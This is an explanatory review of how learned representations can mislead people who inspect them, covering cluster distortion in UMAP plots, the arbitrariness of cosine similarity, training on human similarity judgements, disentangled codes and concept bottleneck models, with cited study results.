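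Reducing data to more than two dimensions does not guarantee that its clusters are preserved either. *Haematology dimension reduction, a large scale application to regular care haematology data* reports 12 clusters in the original blood-test data, but 115, 84 and 81 after UMAP reduced it to 3, 6 and 12 dimensions. The new clusters barely agreed with the old ones, and there were no true labels to show which clustering was better. De Bodt and colleagues advise against any computation on two-dimensional maps, and consider clustering in five to ten dimensions promising but insufficiently tested.

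### One code to plot, another to compute with

Most single-cell researchers already keep two representations. They compress the gene data with PCA, link each cell to its nearest neighbours in the compressed data, and use those links to find clusters and draw a UMAP plot. According to *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data*, this is the de facto standard in the field. In the brain-cancer trial *Laser interstitial thermal therapy and adjuvant pembrolizumab in recurrent high-grade astrocytoma*, for example, researchers used the same 75 PCA dimensions to cluster cells and draw the plot. Machine-learning researchers do much the same. *MAD* (2026), which presents a model trained on microscope images of cells, clusters the model's own representation or a PCA reduction of it, and uses two-dimensional UMAP for display.

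Like an inspection head, the plot discards much of the information in the code it was made from, but that code is still available for the analysis. Problems arise when someone draws a conclusion from the plot that only the original code can support.

Chari and Pachter compared two methods for merging datasets from different laboratory techniques. In the full data, the methods mixed the two sets of pancreas cells to a similar degree. On the UMAP plots, one method seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all, so a researcher choosing by eye would have preferred one for no good reason. In another test, they used software that draws arrows to show how cells develop, and had it take each cell's neighbours from the map. When they changed the number of neighbours used to make the map, some arrows changed direction and new developmental pathways appeared.

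Human genetics has a similar problem. De Bodt and colleagues note that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster on a t-SNE or UMAP map instead of between two. A viewer could conclude that human populations are more sharply divided than they are. On the PCA plot of the same genomes, people from Central and South America with mixed ancestry lie between the groups.

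The plot also doesn't confirm that the clusters are real, even if each cluster's dots form a separate group. Chari and Pachter point out that the common software uses the same network of neighbours for the clustering and the plot, so the two tend to agree even where that network misrepresents the cells. A better check is whether the genes that distinguish the clusters make biological sense.

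## Similarity: what people judge alike and what a task needs kept apart

Software often treats items as similar when they are close together in the full representation, much as people do with dots on a flat map. A photograph search returns the pictures whose representations are closest to the query's, and a diagnostic aid can show a doctor the past cases closest to a new one. Users expect these results to look alike. But training arranges items to suit the task, which may require keeping two very similar-looking things far apart.

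There are two common measures of closeness. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance ‖x − y‖ between two lists of numbers. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where the dot product x · y multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 although they are 5 apart.

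Rotating a representation changes neither measure. Stretching one coordinate generally changes both, even though it loses no information and the head can undo it. Two representations that contain the same information can therefore give an item different neighbours.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out the consequences for recommender systems. The models they studied represent each user and item as a list of numbers, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their two lists. Engineers often measure how similar two items are by the cosine between their lists.

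Multiplying a coordinate by 3 for every film and dividing it by 3 for every user leaves all the predictions unchanged but changes the cosine between two films.

| Version | Film A | Film B | User | Predicted interest in A and B | Cosine of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First coordinate stretched | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (⅔, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
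| Second coordinate stretched | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (2, ⅓) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

Training leaves this freedom if the penalty that keeps the numbers small applies only to the product of the user side and the item side, because every such stretch then gives an equally good model. When the lists are as long as the catalogue, one permitted stretch makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty instead applies to each side separately, the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the penalty on the product gave better predictions on new data, so the better predictor may be the one with arbitrary cosines. Unique cosines may not match anyone's idea of similarity either, and Steck and colleagues leave that question open.

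They suggest training on the cosine itself, or converting the lists back to the original data before comparing them. Their proof covers only linear models. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but did not test any. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines from BERT, an early language model, understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements, even after allowing for words with several meanings.

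### Collecting human judgements

People differ in how they use rating scales, so researchers often ask for a choice instead. In an odd-one-out trial, a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least. This resembles the intruder test for topic models, except that there is no correct answer. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 photographs of objects. In other studies, people see a reference image and two candidates, and pick the candidate more similar to the reference.

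Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, describe how to get comparable choices from a model. Compute a similarity S for each pair of images, and take as the odd one out the image that is not in the most similar pair. A softmax turns this rule into probabilities:

p(a is odd) = exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)].

The temperature T sets how random the choices are. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a dog and a cat, 1 for the dog and a car, and 0 for the cat and the car. With T = 1, the odd one out is the car with probability 67%, the cat with 24% and the dog with 9%.

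No model can match every choice, because people disagree. When 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets, a person's choice matched the most common choice among the others 67.8% of the time.

### Two field mushrooms and a death cap

Photographs A and C show edible field mushrooms, and B shows a death cap, which is deadly. A and B look almost the same apart from their gills, the ribs under the cap, which are pink in the field mushroom and white in the death cap. C is an older mushroom and looks quite different. We can code each photograph with two numbers, the first for the mushroom's overall look and the second for its gills (0 for pink, 1 for white), so that A = (2, 0), B = (3, 1) and C = (7, 0).

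| Code | Distance A to B | Distance A to C | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look and gills | 1.4 | 5 | C, as most people would say |
| Look and 10 × gills | 10.0 | 5 | B, as the task requires |
| Gills only | 1 | 0 | B, as the task requires |

A linear head can identify the death cap from any of these codes, because the gills are enough to distinguish it. The conflict appears when the task relies on distance, because in the code that matches people's judgement, the nearest neighbour of an edible mushroom is a poisonous one.

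Ordinary classifier training favours something like the stretched code, because the loss keeps falling as the classes move further apart. The stretched code still contains the information about overall look, so dividing its second number by 10 restores the human ordering. This can't be done with the gills-only code, which has discarded that information.

### Accurate classifiers and perceptual similarity

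Early deep image classifiers were good at predicting which images people find similar, without being trained to do so. Researchers had also found that more accurate classifiers predicted similarity better. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) tested whether this still held for newer networks. They trained 722 networks to sort ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, into 1,000 categories. The networks varied in depth, width, training time and other settings.

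The human judgements came from a dataset called BAPPS. Each person saw a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, for example a blurred one and a noisy one, and chose the copy closer to the original. A network chooses the copy with the smaller distance to the original, and its Perceptual Score is the average share of people who made the same choice. If four of five people chose the left copy, the network scores 80% for choosing the left and 20% for choosing the right. People score only 73.9% because they often disagree with one another, and an untrained network scores 64.3%, so small differences matter.

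| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Perceptual Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6, narrowed | 20% | 69.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 68.5 |
| ResNet-200 | 65% | 67.6 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 66.3% | 67.2 |

Perceptual Score rises with accuracy up to a peak. Among networks with standard settings beyond that peak, the correlation between the two is −0.84. ResNet-200 (the number is the number of layers) followed the same pattern within a single training run. Its score peaked in the first few passes through the data, then fell in steps as its accuracy rose in steps. A small network that Kumar and colleagues stopped training early reached 70.2 with a better distance formula, equalling the best earlier score from networks trained directly on human judgements.

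Kumar and colleagues tested several explanations, and none accounted for the pattern. The accurate networks were no less sensitive to the distortions, and they scored lower even when each network was judged by its best layer. Training on fewer categories narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

In one experiment, fitting a linear layer on top of each network to match human judgements cut ResNet-6's lead over ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8. So about half of the gap came from how ResNet-200 weighted information it still held. The rest may come from information that ResNet-200 discarded, or kept in a form that a linear layer can't use.

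*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports the same trade-off in vision transformers, a newer type of network. Larger models, longer training and stronger regularisation all lowered agreement with people on a set of distorted images.

Models that can answer questions about images do much better. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), two similarity measures built on image networks, LPIPS and DreamSim, matched human odd-one-out choices 46.2% and 50.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched 57.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.0%. In InternVL3.5, a family of open models, the score rose from 38.9% for the smallest version to 56.0% for a version fourteen times as large. However, these scores measure the models' answers, and a model can answer well even if the distances between its activations are nothing like people's similarity judgments.

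### Examples that help a person decide

In case-based decision support, software shows a person past cases with their labels next to a new case, and the person decides. It usually picks the past cases closest to the new one in a classifier's representation. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested whether cases picked this way are the ones that help people decide.

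They trained one version of an image network only to classify. Another version also learned from people's judgements about which of two images looks closer to a reference image r. Its loss was

λ · (classification loss) + (1 − λ) · Σ max(d(r, closer) − d(r, other) + 1, 0),

with λ set to 0.5. The second term is zero once the image people judged closer is nearer to r by at least 1.

Liu and colleagues collected 4,000 judgements on photographs of butterflies and moths, and 2,000 on chest X-rays, half of which showed pneumonia. In about 16% of the butterfly judgements and 21% of the X-ray judgements, people chose an image from the wrong class over one from the right class, so the mushroom problem also occurs in real data. Liu and colleagues left these judgements out of the training for the butterfly study.

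Online workers with no medical training then classified new images. They saw the nearest example from each class beside each image, but not the model's answer. The table gives the share of images they got right.

| How the examples were chosen | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest for the plain classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
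| Nearest for the jointly trained network | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The plain classifier was about 97% accurate on both tasks. But its examples helped people no more than random ones on X-rays, and they hurt people's performance on butterflies.

Joint training reduced accuracy only slightly. On X-rays, the jointly trained versions scored between 95.4% and 97.1%, compared with 97.3% for the plain classifier. Accuracy on butterflies showed no visible drop, but the test set had only 40 images, so each image accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

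It is less clear why the examples helped so much. When people compared the nearest example each network chose from the predicted class, they preferred the jointly trained network's choice only 53% of the time for butterflies and 52% for X-rays. The X-ray result could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the example of the other class, which Liu and colleagues did not ask people to compare.

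Simulations with fictional insects suggest that better examples can't help someone who doesn't see the features that matter. Joint training made almost no difference (75.9% against 75.3%) when the simulated person noticed only features unrelated to the label. When the person's sense of similarity picked the right class 92% of the time, joint training raised their accuracy from 89.7% to 94.9%.

A designer could instead keep the plain classifier and let a separate network, trained only on human similarity, choose the examples. Liu and colleagues reject this because the examples would come from a different representation than the prediction, which would make the examples "persuasion rather than justification". Their objection is weaker against an inspection head that reads the classifier's own activations, a design they did not test. They also showed people the nearest example of the predicted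 class alongside the farthest example of the other class. This raised accuracy on X-rays to 90.0%, but it would steer people towards the wrong answer whenever the model was wrong, and they advise against it.

### Training on human similarity

People can learn a new category from one or two examples, so a model that arranges things as people do might also learn from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, start from a theoretical argument. A teacher describes a new object to a student only by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?". If the student's representation disagrees with the teacher's on a share ε of the answers, each answer carries

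1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits. That is 1 bit when ε is 0, about 0.53 when it is 0.1, and nothing when it is 0.5. At 0.9 it is 0.53 again, because a student who is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer. Learning should therefore be hardest at medium agreement.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements and found this U shape. Under one measure of alignment, the five networks most aligned with people averaged 60% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that fool most classifiers. The five with medium alignment averaged 10%, and the five least aligned averaged 31%. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from a single example per class. The link was weaker for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs people had judged.

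The good results at low alignment may have another cause. The theory requires a network to disagree with people more than half the time, not just agree with them weakly. The least aligned networks also include the BEiT family, which learns well from few examples, perhaps because of how its developers trained it. And comparing existing networks can't show that making one more human-like would improve it.

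Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues altered the networks directly in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023). As *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) summarises the result, simple transformations that brought the networks closer to human judgements made them worse at other tasks. A transformation that changed the broad arrangement of images but preserved each image's close neighbours kept performance the same or improved it slightly.

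In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several networks on about 14,000 image triplets on which people had agreed unanimously. The images in a triplet had roughly the same subject but differed in pose, layout, colour or number of objects. Afterwards the networks were better at counting objects in 35 of 36 comparisons, at estimating depth in 27 of 36 and at outlining objects in 16 of 20. They were also better at finding the same garment in different photographs, but mostly worse at classifying natural images. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that fine-grained classification suffers because images that look alike may belong to different categories.

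The kind of judgement also mattered. Counting and garment search got worse when Sundaram and colleagues used the same number of triplets from THINGS, where people compare unrelated objects such as an airplane, an elephant and a football. Training on judgements about blur and other low-level distortions had little effect. With the original triplets, garment search improved quickly, then declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above its starting level.

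Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did get broad gains starting from THINGS in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025). They fitted a large vision model to the THINGS choices, used this teacher model to generate similarity judgements for a great many ImageNet triplets, and fine-tuned other networks to match its probabilities. One network that had placed lizards near plants of similar colour and texture placed them near other animals after this training.

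On new odd-one-out trials with broadly different categories, the original networks matched people's majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the fine-tuned networks 66% to 69%. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) links agreement on such coarse judgements to more readable individual features. The fine-tuned networks were also better at classifying images from one example per class in 32 of 40 cases, and gained up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A.

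The results of Sundaram and colleagues and of Muttenthaler and colleagues differ partly because they used different methods and partly because they tested different tasks. Knowing that a lizard belongs with other animals helps a network learn from one labelled lizard, but it doesn't help the network count lizards, for which judgements about layout and number are more useful. Using human similarity judgements lowers performance when the task's categories don't match the differences people notice, as with the mushrooms. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also point to problems such as protein folding, where people have no useful sense of similarity for a network to learn.

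### Picking the most human-like model

Researchers comparing which networks represent images most as people do usually fit a linear transformation to each network before comparing it with human choices. Avitan and Golan did this for 20 networks, using 4.5 million THINGS judgements. Several networks came close to the limit set by human disagreement, and none was significantly better than all the others.

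To test whether the method can identify the right network, they used one fitted network to generate artificial choices, as variable as people's, and then refitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch. The network that had generated the choices should have predicted them best. Even with 4.2 million artificial choices, it did so less than 80% of the time, and with 100,000, a more typical number, less than half the time. A version of OpenAI's CLIP was repeatedly the best predictor of other networks' choices. Restricting the transformation made the right network easier to identify, but the networks then predicted real human choices less well. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise warns that flexible comparisons can hide important differences between systems.

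A fitted layer that predicts human similarity shows that the network has kept the information needed for that prediction, but not that the network's own distances resemble people's, because the fitting may have produced the resemblance. An inspection head trained this way could show an overseer examples that look alike even though the network itself places them far apart.

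## Disentangled representations: one factor per coordinate

Distances compare whole representations, but an overseer might prefer to read one coordinate at a time, like the columns of a spreadsheet. This works only if each coordinate stands for something. In a disentangled representation, each factor that varies in the data has its own coordinate, so changing one factor changes only that coordinate.

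Suppose every image shows one object, and the images differ only in the object's shape, colour and horizontal position. A disentangled code could describe a red square at position 3 as (1, 0, 3), with 1 for square and 0 for red. If the square moves to position 5, the code becomes (1, 0, 5). An entangled code could keep the shape but replace the other two coordinates with their sum and difference. The same move then changes the code from (1, 3, −3) to (1, 5, −5), and someone looking at the second coordinate can't tell a move from a change of colour. Colour and position can still be recovered from their sum and difference, just as the two digits could be recovered from (a + b, a − b).

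Many researchers argued that disentangled codes would be better for tasks as well as for inspection, because a head could learn from fewer examples and handle new combinations of familiar factors. They mostly tested this on synthetic images, where they knew the true factors. Images in dSprites show a white figure on a black background, which varies in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Images in 3D Shapes show a coloured object in a coloured room.

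### The β-VAE objective

The best-known method is the β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE). An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image x into a short code z, and a decoder, which redraws the image from the code. In a VAE, the encoder gives each coordinate a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, write the quantity that training maximises as

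E[log p(x | z)] − β · D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the average log probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so it rises as reconstructions improve. In the second term, q(z | x) stands for the encoder's bell curves for image x, and p(z) for a fixed reference in which every coordinate independently has mean 0 and spread 1. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first is from the second. For one coordinate it equals

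½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The divergence is zero if the encoder gives mean 0 and spread 1, and a coordinate that has these values for every image carries no information. A mean of 1 with a spread of 0.1 gives a divergence of 2.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Averaged over the images, the divergence is an upper limit on how much information the code carries, and β is the penalty per nat. With β = 1, the model is an ordinary VAE.

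Encoding a detail improves the objective only if each nat used for it raises the first term by more than β, so a higher β sets a stricter requirement. Burgess and colleagues showed which details raise that term most per nat by giving a simplified model the true dSprites factors and letting it use more and more information about them. At 3.1 nats, its reconstructions showed only the shape's position. They also showed its size at 7.3 nats, the kind of shape at 15.4 and its rotation at 23.8.

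Raising β should make the encoder discard details in roughly the reverse order, and other experiments fit this. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) reports that some models with β = 4 did not reproduce a cube's rotation and drew it as a cylinder of the right colour in the right place. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) found that models with β = 12 tended to redraw small ellipses as circles.

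The same penalty also helps to separate the factors. Burgess and colleagues suggest that this happens because the encoder sets the spread for each coordinate separately. Position needs finer precision than size, since a shape drawn a few pixels off matches the original badly. A coordinate that mixes the two must give both the same precision, which uses more nats than encoding them separately. When they trained models on images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, an ordinary VAE encoded the two factors in four coordinates, and a β-VAE with β = 150 used two.

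Burgess and colleagues' explanation doesn't show why factors that should be encoded with equal precision would separate. For example, horizontal and vertical position in dSprites always received equal shares of the information in the simplified model. They also proposed letting the code carry more information as training goes on, so that details return after the main factors have separated.

### Why the images can't determine the axes

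In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can find the true factors from images alone unless it makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

1. Suppose size s and position h vary independently, each along a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1, and some process g turns them into an image g(s, h).
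2. Rotate them by 45 degrees, to u = (s + h)/√2 and v = (s − h)/√2. These also vary independently along bell curves with mean 0 and spread 1.
3. Build a second process that takes u and v, undoes the rotation and applies g. It produces exactly the same images, equally often.
4. A method that sees only the images can't tell which process made them. If its code has one coordinate for s and one for h, then changing u alone changes both coordinates, so the code is entangled with respect to the second process.

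Bell curves keep the example simple because a rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The theorem covers any independent factors that vary continuously, since one can stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the factors together, and then reverse the stretching. Like the invertible rewriting in the first section, which preserved a model's behaviour, this change preserves the model's fit to the data.

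People see size, rather than "size plus position", as a natural factor, but that preference doesn't come from the images. Assumptions from outside the data can still be enough to recover the factors. For example, an older method called independent component analysis can recover independent signals that don't follow bell curves if they are mixed only by weighted sums. The separate spreads in a β-VAE are another such assumption, and the theorem doesn't show how well it works in practice.

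Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 models, using six methods, including the β-VAE, at six strengths on seven sets of images, with 50 random starts for each combination. On average, the choice of method accounted for 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together for 59%. The rest came from the random start. They also did not find a way to pick out the good models without labels. The settings that scored best on one dataset, when applied to another and judged by a different score, matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9% of the time.

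### Does the task benefit?

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled codes make it easier to predict the true factors. Higher disentanglement correlated with higher accuracy on the dSprites images, but the link was weaker or absent on some other datasets. To measure how well each code worked with few labels, they divided its accuracy with 100 labelled images by its accuracy with 10,000. They found no reliable link between this ratio and disentanglement, but warned against reading too much into this because few of their models were well disentangled. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes only that disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed to learn a task.

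Other researchers set harder tests. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used picture puzzles. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) used images of a robot finger and a cube. Montero and colleagues withheld combinations of factors from training.

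| Study | Models | Test | Link between disentanglement and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | 12,600 | 100 labels against 10,000 | No reliable link |
| van Steenkiste and colleagues | 360 encoders, 3,600 puzzle solvers | Up to 640,000 training puzzles | Strong on the best scores |
| | | 3.2 million training puzzles | No strong link |
| Dittadi and colleagues | 1,080 | Cube colours new to the predictor only | Strong for decision trees, mild for neural networks |
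| | | Cube colours new to the encoder too | Weaker |
| | | Photographs of a real robot | Minor at best |
| Montero and colleagues | Six settings, plus a decoder given the true factors | Withheld combinations | None |

The puzzles resemble those in intelligence tests. A solver sees a three-by-three grid of images with one missing and picks the missing image from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant along each row. A disentangled code suits these puzzles well because the solver can compare images one coordinate at a time.

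Disentanglement helped early in training, which van Steenkiste and colleagues call the few-sample regime. They trained on 32 new puzzles at every step, though, so even this regime extends to 640,000 puzzles. By the end of training, reconstruction error predicted success much better than disentanglement did. A solver trained on enough puzzles can apparently learn to use an entangled code, but it can't recover information the code leaves out. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the puzzle experiment and again found a benefit only when training examples were few.

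Dittadi and colleagues trained half of their models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor. This mild supervision gets around the theorem, and 29% of these models scored above 99% on a common measure of disentanglement. The researchers then trained predictors to find the positions of the cube and the finger from the code, and tested them on cubes of other colours. Disentanglement helped decision trees most, as expected, because a tree splits the data on one coordinate at a time. A neural network can undo a rotation in its first layer, so it has less to gain. Among the models trained on pairs, the more disentangled ones also reconstructed images better, so some of their advantage may come from information they had kept. This result also shows that separating the factors doesn't have to mean losing detail.

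Montero and colleagues tested directly whether disentangled representations help with new combinations of factors. They divided the dSprites factors into 243 combinations and first left one out of training, which covered certain small ellipses in the bottom right corner. Every model could redraw these ellipses. The researchers then left out all squares in the right half of the image, while still training on squares at the left and other shapes at the right. Every model failed, and so did a decoder that received the true factors instead of a learned code. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, whereas disentangled ones drew a similar shape from the training images of that area.

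The encoder also fails. In a follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained models whose codes matched the true factors almost perfectly on familiar images. The encoder placed the withheld squares among combinations it had seen, and the decoder typically drew an ellipse in the right place. Someone reading the shape coordinate would make the same mistake. This matters for oversight because a code that is easy to read on familiar inputs can still give wrong readings on unusual ones.

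### Testing the codes on people

Most disentanglement scores compare a code with the true factors without involving people. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could use the codes. Each person sees an image and a target, and moves a slider for each coordinate until the decoder's image is close enough to the target. People who understand the sliders should succeed more often.

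On dSprites, people matched 15% of the targets with an ordinary autoencoder, 51% with a VAE and 75% with a decoder that used the true factors. On curves made from a line and a wave, the figures were 34%, 63% and 83%. One student worked out the true-factor sliders almost at once, but found that two of the VAE's sliders moved the shape diagonally. One would expect this kind of rotation if nothing in training favours horizontal and vertical axes.

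Ross and colleagues also used the MNIST digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. In this test they included the β-TCVAE, which penalises dependence between coordinates more directly than the β-VAE does. They also included a version that learned from digit labels too and had a separate control for the digit. Fifteen people tested each code.

| Code | Sliders for style | Reconstruction error | Targets matched |
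|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 15.5 | 38% |
| VAE | 5 | 16.2 | 40% |
| β-TCVAE | 5 | 25.4 | 62% |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 5 | 20.8 | 73% |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 7.2 | 35% |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 10 | 20.7 | 71% |

The codes that people handled best were worse at reconstruction. But the plain β-TCVAE is below the trade-off frontier, because the version with labels did better on both measures. Readability reduced reconstruction accuracy most with ten sliders, because the extra coordinates halved the autoencoder's error while the labelled model hardly used them.

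A code that discards detail can also be easier to control, because it produces fewer different images. Ross and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since the labelled model reproduces more variety than the plain β-TCVAE and people still did better with it. The table may also overstate how well people did with the ten-slider autoencoder, because the analysis left out anyone who matched no target. Only 42% of that code's testers remained, compared with 88% for the labelled model.

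A simpler test gave misleading results. People looked at example images with one coordinate at low, medium and high values, then judged its value in a new image. For the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the entangled autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They could match pictures without understanding the coordinate, and some true factors are hard to judge this way. A wave shifted by a full cycle, for example, looks the same as one that hasn't moved.

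### Conflict or indifference

These results suggest that the choice of axes mostly doesn't affect task performance. With enough training data, a flexible head can use a rotated code about as well as a disentangled one. The axes matter more when labels are scarce or the head reads one coordinate at a time, and in those cases the code that is easier for people to inspect also tends to work better for the task.

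*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) presents a method whose codes keep 89.0% of their accuracy on 3D Shapes when the number of labels falls from 10,000 to 100, compared with 86.3% for the best of four rival methods. But the heads were again decision trees, and the rival methods were also designed to separate factors, so the comparison gives little evidence of how an entangled code would perform.

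*FlowComposer* (2026) studies how models recognise new pairings of an attribute and an object in photographs, such as a wet cat after training on wet dogs and dry cats. Removing the component that separates attributes from objects lowered the results on all three datasets. On some of them, however, separating too strongly also suppressed useful cues, and the separation was still only partial, since the attribute part of the code revealed the object far more often than chance.

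Disentanglement conflicts with task performance when the method separates factors by limiting the information the representation keeps, as the β-VAE does. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (2025) attributes the lower task performance in several earlier studies to this kind of restriction during training, and notes that few researchers have examined the trade-off in recommender systems.

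Correlated factors create another conflict. If large objects mostly appear on the right, a model with independent coordinates for size and position will produce large objects on the left too often. To match the data, its coordinates have to mix size and position. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, proved that when factors are correlated, every model with independent coordinates that fits the data perfectly is entangled. They also trained 4,260 models and found that existing methods failed to separate correlated factors. Since factors in real data are usually correlated, this may be the more serious obstacle. But the researchers could realign the coordinates after training with only a few labels, so the codes still contained the factors in mixed form.

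That makes it possible to keep the task's representation unchanged and build a readable one from it. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) does this with features from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. One of its two scores is the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information about a factor the best coordinate contains than the second-best. The DINO features scored 3%, and the code built from them scored 40%. Part of the difference may reflect the number of coordinates, because a long code has more room to store the same fact twice. The other score differed less, at 26% for the DINO features and 55% for the code. Sparse autoencoders do something similar with language models, but use a large dictionary instead of a few coordinates.

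## Models that must decide through named concepts

The methods in the previous section had to find the factors themselves. When people already know which properties matter, they can label them in the training data and make the model decide from those properties alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) did this for knee X-rays and photographs of birds. In a concept bottleneck model, an encoder g turns the input x into one score per named concept, such as "bone spurs" or "black wings", and a head f computes the answer f(g(x)) using only those scores. People can therefore inspect the same representation that the model uses for the task.

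Suppose a model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 by averaging two concept scores on the same scale, one for joint narrowing and one for bone spurs. It gives a knee 1 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, so the grade is 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the spur score to 0. The model then recomputes the grade as 0.5. With an ordinary network, she could only have rejected the final grade.

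### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example has an input x, the true concept values c and the correct answer y. L_C measures the error in the concept scores, and L_Y measures the error in the answer.

| Training | Encoder g minimises | Head f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
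| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the head learns from true concept values, but in use it receives predicted ones. In sequential training, it learns from the predicted values, so it can adapt to the encoder's mistakes. Joint training also lets the encoder adjust the concept scores to improve the answer, and λ sets the weight given to concept accuracy.

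Koh and colleagues used 36,369 X-rays with ten graded concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The X-ray column gives the typical error (root mean square) on the four-step arthritis scale.

| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
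| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also predicts the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not raise the error on X-rays. On birds, it raised the error by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. The network in the last row did best on birds. But it predicts the concepts as a second output, much like an inspection head, so changing one of its concept predictions can't change its answer.

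The bottlenecks got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the standard network. They also made fewer errors when Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for the test. The standard network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as wing colour, so the attribute was not tied to a single background in training.

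Replacing two of the ten X-ray concepts with their true values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset, so this simulated a radiologist who makes no mistakes. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, as one would expect, since its head had learned from true values. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a low λ of 0.01, correcting its concepts made its grades slightly worse, apparently because its head relied on something in the scores besides the concepts.

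### How a score comes to hold more than its concept

Researchers call this leakage. To see how joint training produces it, suppose the only concept is "bone spurs present", scored from 0 to 1. Half the knees with spurs also have a narrowed joint and should be graded 3, and the other half should be graded 1.

1. If the encoder gives every knee with spurs a score near 1, the head can't tell the two groups apart. Its best answer is 2 for all of them, with a squared error of 1.
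2. Suppose the encoder instead gives 0.95 to the knees with narrowing and 0.75 to the others. The head can turn 0.95 into grade 3 and 0.75 into grade 1, so its error falls to 0.
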